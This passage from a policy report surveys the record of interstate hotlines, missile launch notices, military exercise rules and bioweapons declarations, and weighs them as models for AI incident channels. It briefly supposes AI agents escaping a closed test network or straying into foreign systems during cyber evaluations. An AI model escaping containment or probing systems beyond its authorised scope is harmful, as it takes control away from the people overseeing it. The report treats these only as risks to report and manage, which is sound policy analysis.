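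Johnson's message was not quite true. The Jewish Virtual Library's *Lyndon Johnson Administration* includes declassified orders that the Sixth Fleet's commander gave about two hours before the message. He sent eight armed aircraft with fighter cover to defend the ship, and authorised them to destroy its attackers if necessary. He called off the strikes at about 10:40 a.m., so the planes were no threat to anyone by the time Johnson's message left at 11:17. A Soviet officer who had seen the original orders could still have called the message a lie. The message worked because it was right on the point that mattered to Moscow, that the United States was not entering the war.

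The Soviets could check for themselves whether American and British aircraft had joined the Israeli attack, as Egypt claimed. In his *Message From President Johnson to Premier Kosygin* of 6 June, Johnson objected to similar charges in the Soviet press. A partly censored American memorandum of 8 June suggests that the Soviets were watching both countries' forces closely and knew their aircraft had stayed out. They had little need to trust Johnson's denial because they had already checked it with their own ships and sensors.

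The messages of 10 June were harder to judge. Kosygin warned that unless Israel stopped its operations against Syria within hours, the Soviet Union would act on its own, by military means if necessary. Thompson checked the Russian text to confirm that it included the word "military". Richard Helms, the director of the CIA, tried to learn from friendly governments that still had embassies in Damascus what was happening in Syria.

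Johnson answered at 9:39 a.m. that the Israelis believed the firing had stopped. Kosygin wrote back that this was "not borne out" and that Israel was advancing on Damascus. Both men were passing on an ally's claims. Johnson was repeating what Israel had told American diplomats, and Kosygin was relying on his contacts in Damascus. Both seem to have been partly wrong. The Americans in the room suspected that the Israelis were still pushing forward, while Israel's ambassador insisted that his country was only taking the high ground and had no plans to march on Damascus.

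Nicholas Katzenbach, the State Department's second-in-command, warned the ambassador that American credibility with the Russians would suffer if the United States relayed information from Israel that turned out to be wrong. This is a small piece of evidence against the view that leaders ignore reputation in a crisis, since at least one senior official worried about his government's record for honesty during the crisis.

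Washington also answered Kosygin's threat by turning the Sixth Fleet east, towards Syria. Saunders's *Memorandum for the Record* reports Helms's advice that Soviet submarines following the fleet would tell Moscow at once. Washington kept its hotline message calm, and the Soviets learned about the ships from their own crews.

The crisis eased after a televised meeting of the UN Security Council showed that Israel had accepted ceasefire arrangements. By then Israel had also taken the Golan Heights and was ready to stop. Miller concludes that the hotline intensified the crisis at one critical moment because it carried a threat. That is fair, but the threat also led Katzenbach to press Israel's ambassador for a ceasefire, as Moscow wanted.

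A government's messages on the hotline could fall behind what its own diplomats were doing. On 6 June Johnson proposed a ceasefire and a withdrawal of forces, and Kosygin took more than eight hours to reply. Before he did, the Soviet delegate in New York agreed to a ceasefire without a withdrawal. The Americans would probably have accepted a withdrawal too, but they were happy to hold the Soviets to the ceasefire alone.

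### Pressure and protest, 1971 to 1979

Later leaders used the line to apply pressure. During the war between India and Pakistan in 1971, Henry Kissinger, then national security adviser, sent Moscow a hotline message that he later said was meant "to keep up the pressure". Miller notes that the line's creators had nothing like this in mind.

In October 1973, during another Arab–Israeli war, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev complained over the hotline that Israel was breaking a ceasefire. He was right. Israeli troops were encircling an Egyptian army. President Nixon promised to make Israel stop, but the fighting continued. Brezhnev sent his most dangerous message of the war, a warning on 24 October that he might send in troops without the United States, through the Soviet embassy instead of the hotline. The United States still took it seriously and put its forces on alert around the world.

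The clearest lie on the record concerns Afghanistan. Soviet troops invaded in the last week of December 1979 and killed the country's leader, Hafizullah Amin. UPI (1979) reported that President Carter used the hotline on 28 December to demand a withdrawal and that Brezhnev's answer reached the White House early the next day. Carter had already heard from his ambassador the Soviet explanation that Afghanistan's leader had requested the troops, and he rejected it in his message, which Alpha History reproduces.

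Brezhnev still repeated the claim that the Afghan leadership had asked for the troops. The Wilson Center's *Excerpt from Minutes No 177 of the CC CPSU Politburo meeting* (1979) shows that the Soviet leadership formally approved his reply, which also said that Article 51 of the UN Charter, on self-defence, allowed the deployment. Afghan leaders had asked for Soviet soldiers several times that year, but the claim was misleading because Soviet troops killed Amin, the country's leader.

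In a televised address on 4 January 1980, which the blog Informed Comment (2009) reproduces, Carter told Americans that the Soviets claimed "falsely" to have been invited into Afghanistan. He had already said in an interview that Brezhnev's answer was untrue, and that the invasion had changed his opinion of Soviet aims more than anything else in his presidency. The United States imposed sanctions and secretly sent weapons to the Afghan rebels.

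It is hard to say how much of Carter's response was punishment for the lie, since he had ample reason to respond to the invasion itself. The false message gained Moscow very little because Washington already knew that Amin was dead. The two governments kept the hotline after the lie was exposed, and in 1984 they agreed to add fax machines to it. This suggests that a government can still want to receive a rival's messages after catching it lying over a hotline.

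### The cyber line and the 2016 election

In June 2013 Presidents Obama and Putin agreed to set up a direct voice line between a White House official and a senior member of Russia's Security Council for use in cyber incidents. They also agreed to send questions about such incidents through their countries' Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which handle arms control notices around the clock.

The Obama administration used the hotline system on 31 October 2016, about a week before the presidential election, to warn Moscow that the United States had detected malicious activity from Russian servers against American election systems and would treat interference as unacceptable. Accounts differ on which circuit carried the message. The *Washington Post* later reported that Russia confirmed receipt the next day but replied only after the election, with a denial. In 2018 American prosecutors charged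 Russian military intelligence officers with hacking the Democratic Party and election offices.

Some American officials believed that their warnings had deterred worse interference, such as tampering with votes. They may have been right, but Russia may never have planned to do that, and the stolen emails were already public by 31 October. An AI hotline would have to handle similar cases. In this one, the sender did not want to reveal how it knew, the accused government could deny everything, and satellites could not show a third party who was right.

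### Why Beijing often does not answer

Washington and Beijing agreed to set up a hotline between their presidents in 1998 and another between their defence ministries in 2008, but China's leaders have repeatedly declined to talk when Washington most wanted them to. Freeman and McFarland (2026), in *Seatbelts for Speeders*, trace the pattern to 1999, when American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake and President Jiang Zemin refused for days to take President Clinton's call. In April 2001, after an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided over the South China Sea, China's foreign ministry waited 12 hours to answer a call from the American ambassador.

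The defence link has done little to change this. When House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in August 2022, neither the US defence secretary nor the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff could reach his Chinese counterpart. In February 2023, after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call on the same link. His ministry explained that Washington had not "created the proper atmosphere". American officials had thought the link was meant for incidents of this kind.

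The one clear success came in the autumn of 2020, when Chinese leaders feared that President Trump might start a conflict before the election. General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, used the link to assure his Chinese counterpart that this would not happen. Freeman and McFarland attribute the success partly to retired officers and other unofficial contacts, who had told the Pentagon what was worrying Beijing. Milley could have given the same assurance if an attack had been planned, but China could also watch American forces for signs of preparation, as Moscow had in 1967.

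Chinese strategists have several reasons for not answering hotline calls. The best known is that hotlines encourage risk-taking, as seat belts might encourage speeders. If American commanders know that a call can settle a collision, they may send aircraft closer to the Chinese coast. In this view, a hotline also makes such flights look legitimate, when Beijing wants them to stop.

A simple calculation shows why the argument has force. Suppose American aircraft make 100 close flights a year, each flight has a 1-in-1,000 chance of a collision, and one collision in five leads to fighting. The chance of fighting is then about 2% a year. If a working hotline halves the share of collisions that lead to fighting, the chance falls to 1%, and the Americans would have to double their flights to bring it back to 2%. If they made 150 flights, the chance would be 1.5%, still lower than before the hotline.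 Washington would call that a success, but Beijing might not, because it objects to the flights as well as the fighting, and there would be 50% more flights.

Ignoring calls has not kept American forces away from China. The United States continued its surveillance flights and naval patrols nearby through more than two decades of unanswered calls. This suggests that American commanders do not base their plans on whether China will answer, although nobody knows what they would do if the line worked. Refusing calls also does not prevent accidents, including those caused by China's own pilots.

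Beijing also has reasons to avoid hotlines that would remain even if it stopped believing that they encourage risk-taking. Freeman and McFarland describe Chinese writing that treats a crisis as a chance to show resolve and gain leverage, which a quick call could waste. Some Chinese scholars add that hotlines suited the United States and the Soviet Union because the two were military equals, while a weaker China benefits from secrecy. Chinese officials also prefer to resolve disputes over American policy towards China, which they see as the root cause of crises, before they discuss crisis management.

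Bureaucracy also explains some of the silence. A Chinese officer who talks to a foreign government without permission risks suspicion at home, so officers wait for the top leaders to decide on a response. The Jamestown Foundation's *Understanding the PRC’s Selective Use of Military Hotlines* describes a procedure with separate steps for requesting, agreeing to and scheduling a call, and 48 hours to respond. When the article appeared, China's defence minister did not sit on the Central Military Commission, the body that commands the armed forces.

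It would be rash to treat an unanswered call as a sign that Chinese leaders see no immediate danger, because leaders who were frightened and still arguing about what to do would also leave the phone unanswered for a day or two. The article draws this inference from the premise that Beijing picks up only when it fears escalation, and the balloon and the 2020 call fit that reading.

Freeman and McFarland discuss a proposal by Christian Ruhl, an expert on global risks, for a text line with a button that confirms receipt without committing anybody to a reply. A junior officer could press it while the leadership deliberates. The button also seems sensible for the US–China incident channel, since warnings about AI will reach the same hierarchy. It would not help if the government receiving the message wanted its rival to worry.

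### Neighbours and navies

Hotlines between lower-ranking officers have a better record where both sides can see the same ground. The heads of military operations in India and Pakistan have had a direct telephone line for decades and use it for routine talks as well as emergencies. On 10 May 2025, after four days of missile and drone strikes, Pakistan's director called his Indian counterpart and the two agreed to stop firing within hours. Each side could easily check whether the other had stopped, because its own soldiers were the ones under fire. Both alleged violations that night, but the ceasefire then held.

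China and India have at least six lines between local commanders along their disputed border. According to the Jamestown article, these are the only Chinese hotlines that work without the 48-hour window. China will therefore answer when the matter is local, the officers know the facts and neither government has to make a statement. But some of these lines already existed in June 2020, when soldiers on the border fought with clubs and stones and at least 24 men died.

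North and South Korea have had direct lines, on and off, since 1971, and the North treats them as something it can withdraw. It cut them in June 2020 in protest at leaflets activists sent over the border, restored them in July 2021, and stopped answering two weeks later because of American and South Korean military exercises. It started answering again that October, then stopped in April 2023. The two sides normally make test calls every day, so the South notices immediately when the North doesn't answer. This lets the North signal its displeasure, but the South loses the channel just as tension rises. An AI hotline with daily test calls would give either government the same easy way to protest.

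Before the US and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea agreement in 1972, their warships had been shadowing each other at close range and occasionally colliding. The agreement required captains to keep clear of each other, use agreed signals and not aim their weapons in mock attacks. Complaints went through naval attachés, and officers from both navies met once a year to review the incidents. These meetings continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, when much other contact stopped.

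Three features probably helped. The officers who met were sailors with similar problems, they worked out of public view, and both crews had seen each incident and often had photographs of it, so the other crew would have had evidence against a false complaint. AI incidents seldom provide both sides with such evidence. The agreement's rules could help captains avoid accidents, but they did not prevent collisions that a government intended. In the Black Sea in February 1988, Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ships that Moscow accused of entering Soviet waters.

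The annual review seems the easiest part to copy. It let each navy regularly ask about events that had not caused a crisis, and so learn how honest the other was about small things. The United States and China signed a looser maritime agreement in 1998, but China has tended to suspend military contacts when relations deteriorate.

### False callers and false messages

In November 2008, during the terrorist attacks on Mumbai, a man claiming to be India's foreign minister phoned Pakistan's president and threatened war. Pakistan put its air force on high alert. The call was a hoax, as the Pakistani newspaper *Dawn* reported the following week. The caller had used an ordinary telephone and got past the usual checks.

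A president who receives an alarming call can use a hotline to ask whether it was real, which is a good argument for having one. The risk of fake calls is also an argument for using text with cryptographic keys, although keys do not help if somebody takes control of the machine at the other end or an official there acts without authority. A second line through different offices would make either deception harder.

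A genuine sender may also mean to deceive. Miller warns that a hostile government could use a hotline to mislead its rival or prepare a surprise. No hotline message is publicly known to have concealed a surprise attack, but the Soviet assurances about Cuba, sent through other private channels, came close. In that case, and again over Afghanistan and the 2016 election, the sender made false statements about its own conduct, where it had most to gain from deception. Moscow's warning about Israel's advance in 1967 was exaggerated but still worth investigating.

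### How far the record can be trusted

The full messages are public in few of these cases. Freeman and McFarland write that Washington and Moscow used their line dozens of times, yet apart from 1967 the public knows most of those messages only from brief official mentions or memoirs. Caspar Weinberger, the US defence secretary, called the line "invaluable in major crises" in 1983, but he was not a neutral judge. Governments also choose what to release, so messages that misled somebody or made a crisis worse may still be unreleased.

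Even with complete records, it would be hard to tell whether a hotline helped end a crisis. Leaders who write to each other in a crisis usually want to avoid war already, so the line may contribute little to a peaceful ending. Kennedy and Khrushchev ended the Cuban missile crisis without a hotline. On the morning of the *Liberty* attack, the State Department told a Soviet diplomat about the aircraft an hour before Johnson's hotline message left. Moscow would probably have received the same news without the hotline, though later and without the president's name on it. Washington and Moscow did not use the line in the weeks before the 1967 war, when restraint might have prevented the fighting.

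Recent use has also been sparse. The United States and Russia opened a military line after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. That November, an American official told Reuters that they had used it only once. They did not use it when a Ukrainian missile fell on Poland and killed two people, even though many feared for some hours that the missile was Russian.

The case for hotlines therefore rests more on their low cost than on proof that they have prevented a war. The Moscow–Washington line required some teleprinters, cables and staff. A one-in-a-hundred chance of stopping a single nuclear exchange in sixty years would have justified that expense, but historians could not detect an effect that small from a dozen known crises.

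## Does advance notice prevent misreading when nobody can inspect?

An advance notice explains an action before it can alarm the other side, whereas leaders usually use a hotline after the alarm. Notices of missile tests have worked well for decades without inspectors, mainly because the country receiving the notice can watch the launch for itself. Notices of army exercises have a worse record because soldiers are harder to count from a distance. Most AI activity is harder to observe than missile launches or army exercises.

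### How a launch notice works

In its first minutes, a missile test looks much like the start of an attack. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to warn each other before launching missiles beyond their own territory in the other's direction. In 1988 they extended the promise to every launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile.

The *Agreement on Notifications of Launches of Intercontinental Ballistic Missiles* (1988), as published by FAS, requires the sender to give the planned date, launch area and impact area at least 24 hours ahead. For a submarine, the launch area can be as vague as a quarter of an ocean, so the notice does not reveal the submarine's position. The sender must give coordinates for the impact area but can make it as large as it likes. A notice is valid for four days, and the sender need not report a cancellation, or a delay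 within those four days. The sender also need not name the type of missile or explain the test.

The receiver can check all this quickly. Satellites detect the heat of the exhaust soon after launch, radars follow the missile as it climbs, and within minutes computers can estimate where it will land. If Russia has announced a flight from its north-west to Kamchatka, in its far east, and the missile turns towards North America instead, the notice will reassure nobody in Washington. A lie would gain Moscow a few minutes at most. In the earlier model's terms, the chance of exposure is close to 1, and exposure comes before the lie has achieved its purpose.

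The receiver can also spot omissions, which it usually cannot do with other kinds of message. If American sensors record 20 Russian launches in a year but Russia gave notice of only 19, American officials can calculate a reporting rate of 95% and ask about the missing notice.

Alberque, Pomper and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Miscalculation*, found no reported disruption of the 1988 agreement since it took effect. The two governments keep most compliance data confidential, so this conclusion rests partly on the absence of accusations from either side. That absence is still useful evidence, because each would have noticed an unannounced launch. After Russia stopped implementing New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons, in February 2023, it said it was still sending notices. It also notified Washington before it fired an Oreshnik missile at the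 Ukrainian city of Dnipro in November 2024. The notice made Washington less likely to mistake the missile for one aimed at NATO, but it did not protect Dnipro.

More ambitious schemes have done worse. The START I treaty of 1991 required each side to name the type of missile it was launching and give the other side access to the measurements the missile transmitted in flight, but those rules lapsed in 2009. In 2000 the American and Russian governments agreed to open a centre in Moscow where 16 Americans and 19 Russians would share data from their early-warning systems. The centre never opened because the governments disagreed about missile defence, money, taxes and legal liability.

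### The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers

The US and Russia send launch notices through two offices called Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, one in the US State Department and one in Russia's defence ministry. The US and Soviet governments agreed to create them in September 1987. Sam Nunn and John Warner, the American senators behind the idea, had wanted places where the two sides could also discuss nuclear doctrine and manage crises. According to *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, 2023), CIA reports from the time show that Soviet negotiators insisted on a narrower role.

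The centers therefore mostly pass on messages that treaties require, in fixed formats, at any hour. Staff test the line every two hours and translate messages as they arrive. A duty officer can send a routine notice without a minister's permission, which is an advantage over the Chinese hotlines, where officers wait for the top leaders to decide.

According to its director, the American center sent or received 12,892 messages under New START between 2017 and 2022, 9,342 under the Vienna Document on European armies, and only 26 about cyber security. The cyber notices are the closest existing parallel to notices about AI. A treaty obliges states to report each movement of a missile or bomber, and both sides know what counts as a bomber, but governments have much more freedom to decide which cyber events to mention.

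Gottemoeller and Zhukov accept that message counts do not prove that the centers make war less likely. Their best example is from 11 September 2001, when the United States raised its military alert level while the Pentagon's link to the Russian military was down. The State Department used its center to tell Moscow that the alert was "not directed at Russia". The message was sensible, but it was easy to believe because television coverage had already made the reason for the alert clear.

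When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 and Vladimir Putin announced a special alert for his nuclear forces, the United States postponed a long-range missile test rather than send the usual notice and go ahead. American officials apparently did not want to rely on a notice to prevent Russia from misreading the test that week.

### The Norwegian rocket

A true notice can also get lost after it arrives. On 21 December 1994 scientists at the Andøya rocket range in northern Norway asked their foreign ministry to tell other countries about a rocket that would study the northern lights. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nuclear Close Calls* (2018) gives the launch window as 15 January to 10 February. EUCOM, the American military command for Europe, says thirty countries were notified, including Russia.

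The rocket took off on the morning of 25 January 1995. It was much bigger than the 607 rockets that Norwegian scientists had launched since 1962, and about the size of an American Trident, a submarine-launched nuclear missile. A radar near Olenegorsk in north-western Russia detected it, and the early-warning system raised an alarm. The radar crew had apparently never heard about the launch.

Accounts differ on how far the notice got. The museum says it never reached Russian officials. Gottemoeller and Zhukov write that Russia's foreign ministry received it but the defence ministry never did, for reasons still unknown. In *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, Podvig (2025) thinks the most likely explanation is that the radar operators, and perhaps their command centre, did not receive it.

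The next day President Boris Yeltsin said that he had used his "nuclear briefcase", the terminal that connects the president to his commanders. Peter Pry, a former CIA official, later called this the most dangerous moment of the missile age. Podvig is much less worried, and rated the danger at 3 out of 10 in an interview for Russia Matters' *This Week in History* (2020). No knowledgeable and disinterested source has confirmed that anyone activated the briefcase on the day of the launch, and some evidence suggests that officials demonstrated it to Yeltsin the day after. Russian procedure was also to wait for nuclear explosions on Russian soil before firing back. Podvig's case seems stronger, though the Russian records are thin.

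Even so, a true notice sent more than a month early failed badly. It had to pass from the scientists to Norway's foreign ministry, then to Russia's foreign ministry, its defence ministry and the radar crew. If each of these four handovers works 95% of the time, nearly one notice in five still gets lost. The long window did not help either, because a crew that did get the notice would have had to remember it for 27 days, compared with four under the 1988 agreement.

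Gottemoeller and Zhukov argue that the notice would have reached the right people if Norway had sent it to the Russian risk reduction center. They are probably right, because that center is inside the defence ministry, but somebody would still have had to tell the radar crew. Norway changed its notification procedures after the incident.

### Missile notices outside the 1988 agreement

India and Pakistan agreed in 2005 to announce tests of surface-to-surface ballistic missiles at least three days before a five-day launch window opens. Test sites must be at least 40 kilometres from the border and the Line of Control in Kashmir, and test missiles may not fly within 40 kilometres of those lines or land within 75 kilometres of them. These distances make the notices more useful because a radar operator who sees a missile heading for the border knows that it is breaking the rules, even if his government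 received notice of a test.

Alberque and colleagues point out that the agreement leaves out cruise missiles, such as the BrahMos that India launched into Pakistan by accident in 2022. They add that it allows several launches in one window, so a government could in theory hide an attack among announced tests. Each country complains that the other has failed to announce some launches.

Under the Hague Code of Conduct, a voluntary code from 2002, more than 140 member states are supposed to announce their ballistic missile tests and space launches. A notice gives the general class of rocket, the launch window, the launch area and the direction. Russia had proposed a rival scheme, in which an international center would detect launches and tell every member about them, but the proposal failed. China, Pakistan, North Korea, Iran and Israel have not joined the code.

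Russia sent notices under the code from 2004 but stopped in 2008, complaining that the United States was not sending any. The Moscow Times' *U.S. Agrees to Announce Missile Launches* reported that the United States began sending them in 2010, partly to encourage Russia to resume. Because members keep their notices confidential, outsiders cannot tell how well either country has complied since then.

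China has no launch-notice agreement with the United States, though it has had one with Russia since 2009. On 25 September 2024, China fired an intercontinental missile more than 11,000 kilometres into the Pacific, its first such test there since 1980. It said it had told "relevant countries" beforehand, reportedly the United States, Australia, France, Japan and New Zealand. French Polynesia complained that nobody had told it.

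Alberque and colleagues suggest that Beijing may fear a formal agreement would help American intelligence, because ships and aircraft would know when and where to watch. It may also not want to draw attention to how often it tests. In 2021 China tested more ballistic missiles than the rest of the world combined. China does regularly and publicly warn pilots and sailors to keep out of an area for a few hours. These warnings need not mention a missile, so they can protect people nearby without revealing much to foreign militaries. Alberque and colleagues hope that this habit, and the 2024 notice, could lead to a formal agreement, but one notice in 44 years is weak evidence of a trend.

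### Counting soldiers

A satellite can detect a missile launch in seconds, but it can't easily tell 12,000 soldiers in a forest from 20,000. The European rules on military exercises therefore came to depend on inspection.

| Rules | Exercises that need notice | Time ahead | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helsinki Final Act, 1975 | More than 25,000 troops | 21 days | Observers, if the host invites them |
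| Stockholm Document, 1986 | 13,000 troops or 300 tanks | 42 days | Inspections on demand, up to three a year in each country |
| Vienna Document, 2011 version | 9,000 troops or 250 tanks, with further limits for other heavy weapons | 42 days | Inspections on demand, plus visits to check declared units |

Under the Helsinki rules, a government that received a bad notice could only complain. In September 1981, while the Solidarity movement was challenging Poland's communist rulers, the Soviet Union announced a huge exercise called Zapad-81 but left out the number of troops. The United States objected, but it had no right to send anyone to count the troops.

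Under the Stockholm rules, a host had to let inspectors in within 36 hours of a request. American officers made the first such inspection, near Minsk, in August 1987. A government that planned to understate an exercise now had to consider that foreign inspectors might arrive on a day they had chosen. Honest governments also benefited, because they could prove their numbers to a neighbour that doubted them. However, an inspection lasts only two days, and a host can refuse further inspections after three in a year, which is too few to cover much of a country the size of Russia.

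Governments also learned to stay under the thresholds. Four separate exercises of 8,500 soldiers put 34,000 in the field without requiring a notice. For Zapad 2017, Russia and Belarus declared 12,700 troops, just below the 13,000 at which they would have had to invite observers. Western estimates were several times higher.

Snap exercises are another loophole. If the troops get no warning, the government doesn't have to tell anyone else until the exercise starts. The exception makes sense, because armies need to test how fast they can react. But on 26 February 2014 Putin ordered a surprise exercise with about 150,000 troops, and the next day Russian soldiers without insignia seized the parliament in Crimea.

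### Ukraine's request in February 2022

The Vienna Document also lets a state ask another to explain unusual military activity and requires an answer within 48 hours. Ukraine used this right on 11 February 2022. According to Ukrinform's *Ukraine requests OSCE meeting over Russia's military build-up*, Russia had to give the exact areas of its activity near Ukraine, the end date, the names and number of units, and the types of weapons they had.

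Russia did not answer by the deadline, and Ukraine called a meeting of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), the body that oversees the Vienna Document. Russia circulated a letter a few hours after the deadline. Suspilne, Ukraine's public broadcaster, reported that the Ukrainian foreign ministry refused to count it as a reply because it was late and did not address the substance. Russia stayed away from the meeting, saying it was carrying out no unusual military activity, TASS reported in *Ukraine’s request for consultations under Vienna Document groundless*.

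Belarus gave a similar answer, telling the Baltic states that its exercise with Russian troops was too small to fall under the reporting rules. Estonia called this answer "insufficient", according to Defense News' *Ukraine joins Baltic nations in OSCE query of Russian troop movements* (2022).

In *U.S. Statement for the Vienna Document Joint PC-FSC Chapter III Meeting* (2022), a speech to the OSCE meeting on 18 February, the American ambassador estimated that Russia had 169,000 to 190,000 personnel in and near Ukraine, up from about 100,000 on 30 January. Russia invaded six days later.

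Russia's evasive answer in 2022 was nearly the same as the one it gave in April 2021, when Ukraine asked about an earlier build-up. Most of those troops then went back to their bases. Kyiv Post's *Ukraine Triggers Risk Reduction Measure Through OSCE* reports that Russia also gave no proper answer in 2014, the year it took Crimea. If Russia stonewalls whether or not it plans to attack, Ukraine's allies could learn almost nothing about its plans from the 2022 answer. The useful evidence that year was the number of troops and how fast it was rising, which the United States had collected itself.

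The request did put Russia's denial on record in front of more than fifty governments, which may have helped Ukraine win support after the invasion. That is a modest benefit for a mechanism meant to reduce the risk of war.

### Which AI activities could governments announce?

AI training runs, unlike missile launches, are neither rare nor highly visible, and they can be denied afterwards. Even a rival that can see a data center cannot see what it is computing, so if a government announced one large training run and its companies carried out three, the rival might never find out. Training runs might still belong in a yearly declaration, but advance notice exists to keep events from being mistaken for attacks, and few people would mistake a training run for one.

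Notices make more sense for AI activity that reaches other people's computers.

| Activity | What another government would observe | Likely value of a notice |
|---|---|---|
| Training a large model | Perhaps the data center's power use | Low |
| Testing agents in a closed network | Nothing, unless an agent gets out | Low, except to help explain an escape |
| Cyber exercise with agents on military networks | Stray traffic, perhaps units on alert | Moderate |
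| Releasing large numbers of agents onto the web | A jump in automated traffic | Moderate |
| Large cyber evaluation on the open internet | Connection attempts, their sources, timing and methods | High |

To explain the last row, suppose a developer wants to test how well its agents find weak points in real networks, and some owners have agreed to serve as targets. The agents work over the public internet, so a few may stray into systems in another country. To officials there, this would look like a foreign state probing their networks. A notice could stop them from reading the intrusion as an attack, though it would not make it legal.

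Such a notice could closely follow the 1988 agreement. It would give the dates, the internet addresses the agents will use, the networks they may touch, and the phone number of someone who can stop the test. It would not need to describe the model or how the developer built it, just as a launch notice need not describe the missile. There is some precedent in civilian research, where universities that scan the whole internet often publish their scanners' addresses and let network owners opt out.

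The receiver could then compare the traffic in its logs with the notice. It could also borrow from the Indian–Pakistani agreement and insist that no test enter certain areas, such as hospitals, power grids and military networks. An agent in a hospital's network would then breach the agreement even if it came from an announced address. Without such a rule, a hostile government could announce a test and use it as cover for an attack.

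But suspicious events are far more common on networks than in the sky. Suppose a ministry's systems log 10,000 suspicious connection attempts a day, and an announced test accounts for 50 of them. The notice explains only half of one percent of what the ministry's analysts see, so it is unlikely to reassure them much. They also could not work out the sender's reporting rate, as American officials do with missile launches, because they cannot tell how many of the other 9,950 attempts came from unannounced tests. A notice would help more with rare events, such as a successful break-in by an agent that nobody recognises.

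An honest notice can also turn out to be wrong. Unlike a missile, an AI agent can change targets during a test, and it may find a route to a system that nobody planned to touch. The notice should therefore commit the sender to report any departure from the plan, and it must include a telephone number that someone will answer at any hour.

Developers would also object that defenders who know the dates and addresses can block the agents or watch for them, so the test no longer shows how the agents would do against an unsuspecting network. A rival's intelligence service could also record the traffic and learn what the model can do, which is similar to China's apparent worry about missile notices. Telling only a few officials would reduce both problems, but then the people who look after the hospital's computers might never get the notice, like the radar crew in 1995.

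Finally, the governments would have to decide which tests are large enough to announce. A threshold of 1,000 agents would encourage developers to run several tests of 900, as armies have split exercises to stay below troop thresholds. A better rule would require notice of any test in which agents with hacking tools can reach systems whose owners have not agreed to take part. A developer couldn't avoid this rule by splitting a test into smaller ones, although it could still choose not to tell its government.

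## Are unverified declarations honest?

Unlike a launch notice, which covers one event, a declaration is meant to cover everything of a certain kind that a state holds or does, so the main worry is that states will leave things out. The worst known abuse of a declaration system involved biological weapons.

### The biological returns

The Biological Weapons Convention has banned germ weapons since 1975, but it has no inspectors. In 1986 its members agreed to exchange information every year to reduce "ambiguities, doubts and suspicions" about their work. According to *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025), a paper by the convention's four-person secretariat, the BWC Implementation Support Unit, the exchange covered four subjects at first and eight from 1991. Since the last revision, in 2011, states have had six forms to complete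 by 15 April each year, covering their laboratories and biodefence programmes, disease outbreaks, publication of research, relevant laws, vaccine factories, and past offensive or defensive programmes.

The convention has 189 members, and a record 113 of them filed returns in 2024. Another 108 returns had arrived by 12 September 2025. In a briefing that August, transcribed in the United Nations' *The Sixth Session of the Working Group* (2025), Daniel Feakes, the head of the secretariat, told delegates that 35 members had never filed a return, down from 62 in 2020. About 65% of the 2025 returns received by then were open only to other members, which left roughly 36 for the public to read.

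Few officials seem to read the declarations. The secretariat polled about 60 national officials who deal with the convention, and only 7%, or about four people, said they regularly looked at other countries' declarations. Another 29% never looked. Intelligence agencies may read them more closely, but the officials who exchange them are unlikely to catch a false one.

Some errors are innocent, as Puscas pointed out. Feakes said that officials often have no legal power to demand the facts from other ministries, and 42% of those polled had done the job for only a year or two. An error is therefore weak evidence of a hidden weapons programme. Suppose 5% of states have such a programme, and that 90% of those states and 40% of the others file a return with a serious error. Finding a serious error then raises the chance that a state has a programme from 5% to only about 11%.

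Feakes also told delegates that the returns are "neither declarations nor a substitute for verification". Diplomats at the convention use "declaration" only for statements that a verification system would require. The returns are declarations in the ordinary sense, but he was right that they were not designed to show whether a state is obeying the treaty.

### What the Soviet Union hid

The Soviet Union submitted declarations under the Biological Weapons Convention while it was running a biological weapons programme. According to Leitenberg's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014), Soviet leaders approved a massive expansion of the programme at the end of 1971, a few months before they signed the convention. By then, American and Soviet negotiators had removed on-site verification from the British draft. The programme grew to 40 or 50 research, development and production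 facilities, some of them under Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation. Standby factories could have begun making thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of being ordered to.

Defectors revealed the secret. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of Biopreparat's main institutes, defected to Britain in October 1989. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director, defected in the autumn of 1992, according to slides from the University of Maryland (2013). Britain and the United States confronted Moscow in March 1990, and their leaders and diplomats raised the matter as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. Mikhail Gorbachev repeatedly denied that the programme existed, although Politburo papers show that he knew about it.

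Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992, under American pressure. That September his deputy foreign minister, Grigory Berdennikov, told reporters that the Soviet Union "was violating this convention" and that the work had run from 1946 until March 1992 (Los Angeles Times, 1992). He said Yeltsin had ended it by decree in April. The American and British governments believed it was still going on when he spoke, so even the confession may have been partly false.

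The Soviet returns probably did not mislead the American or British government for long. Leitenberg's account of the exposure does not mention them. Officials in both countries relied on a former director of one of the institutes, and they continued to believe him even when Gorbachev contradicted him. The returns may have had more influence on countries without large intelligence services, which had little other information.

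In principle, a false declaration also gives investigators something to check. When a defector names an institute, they can look up whether his government declared it and what work it reported there. If the institute is missing, they can ask the government why. But a state can keep every entry true by listing an institute under its real name and address, describing its vaccine research accurately, and leaving out the weapons work in the next building. There is no sign that investigators caught the Soviet Union by checking its declarations, and Pasechnik's testimony left them little need to.

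The people who prepare a declaration may not know that it is false. Leitenberg writes that Soviet military officials habitually lied to Gorbachev and the Politburo about the programme. If they misled the country's leaders, they could also mislead the diplomats who prepared its declarations.

Outsiders learned more from access than from paperwork. American and European aid programmes paid to convert sites run by Biopreparat and the agriculture ministry to civilian work, and the foreigners who came with the money could see that the work was legitimate. Russia also promised in September 1992 to open its military laboratories, but its negotiators dragged out the talks until they collapsed in 1996. The three main military laboratories were still closed to outsiders in 2014, according to Leitenberg.

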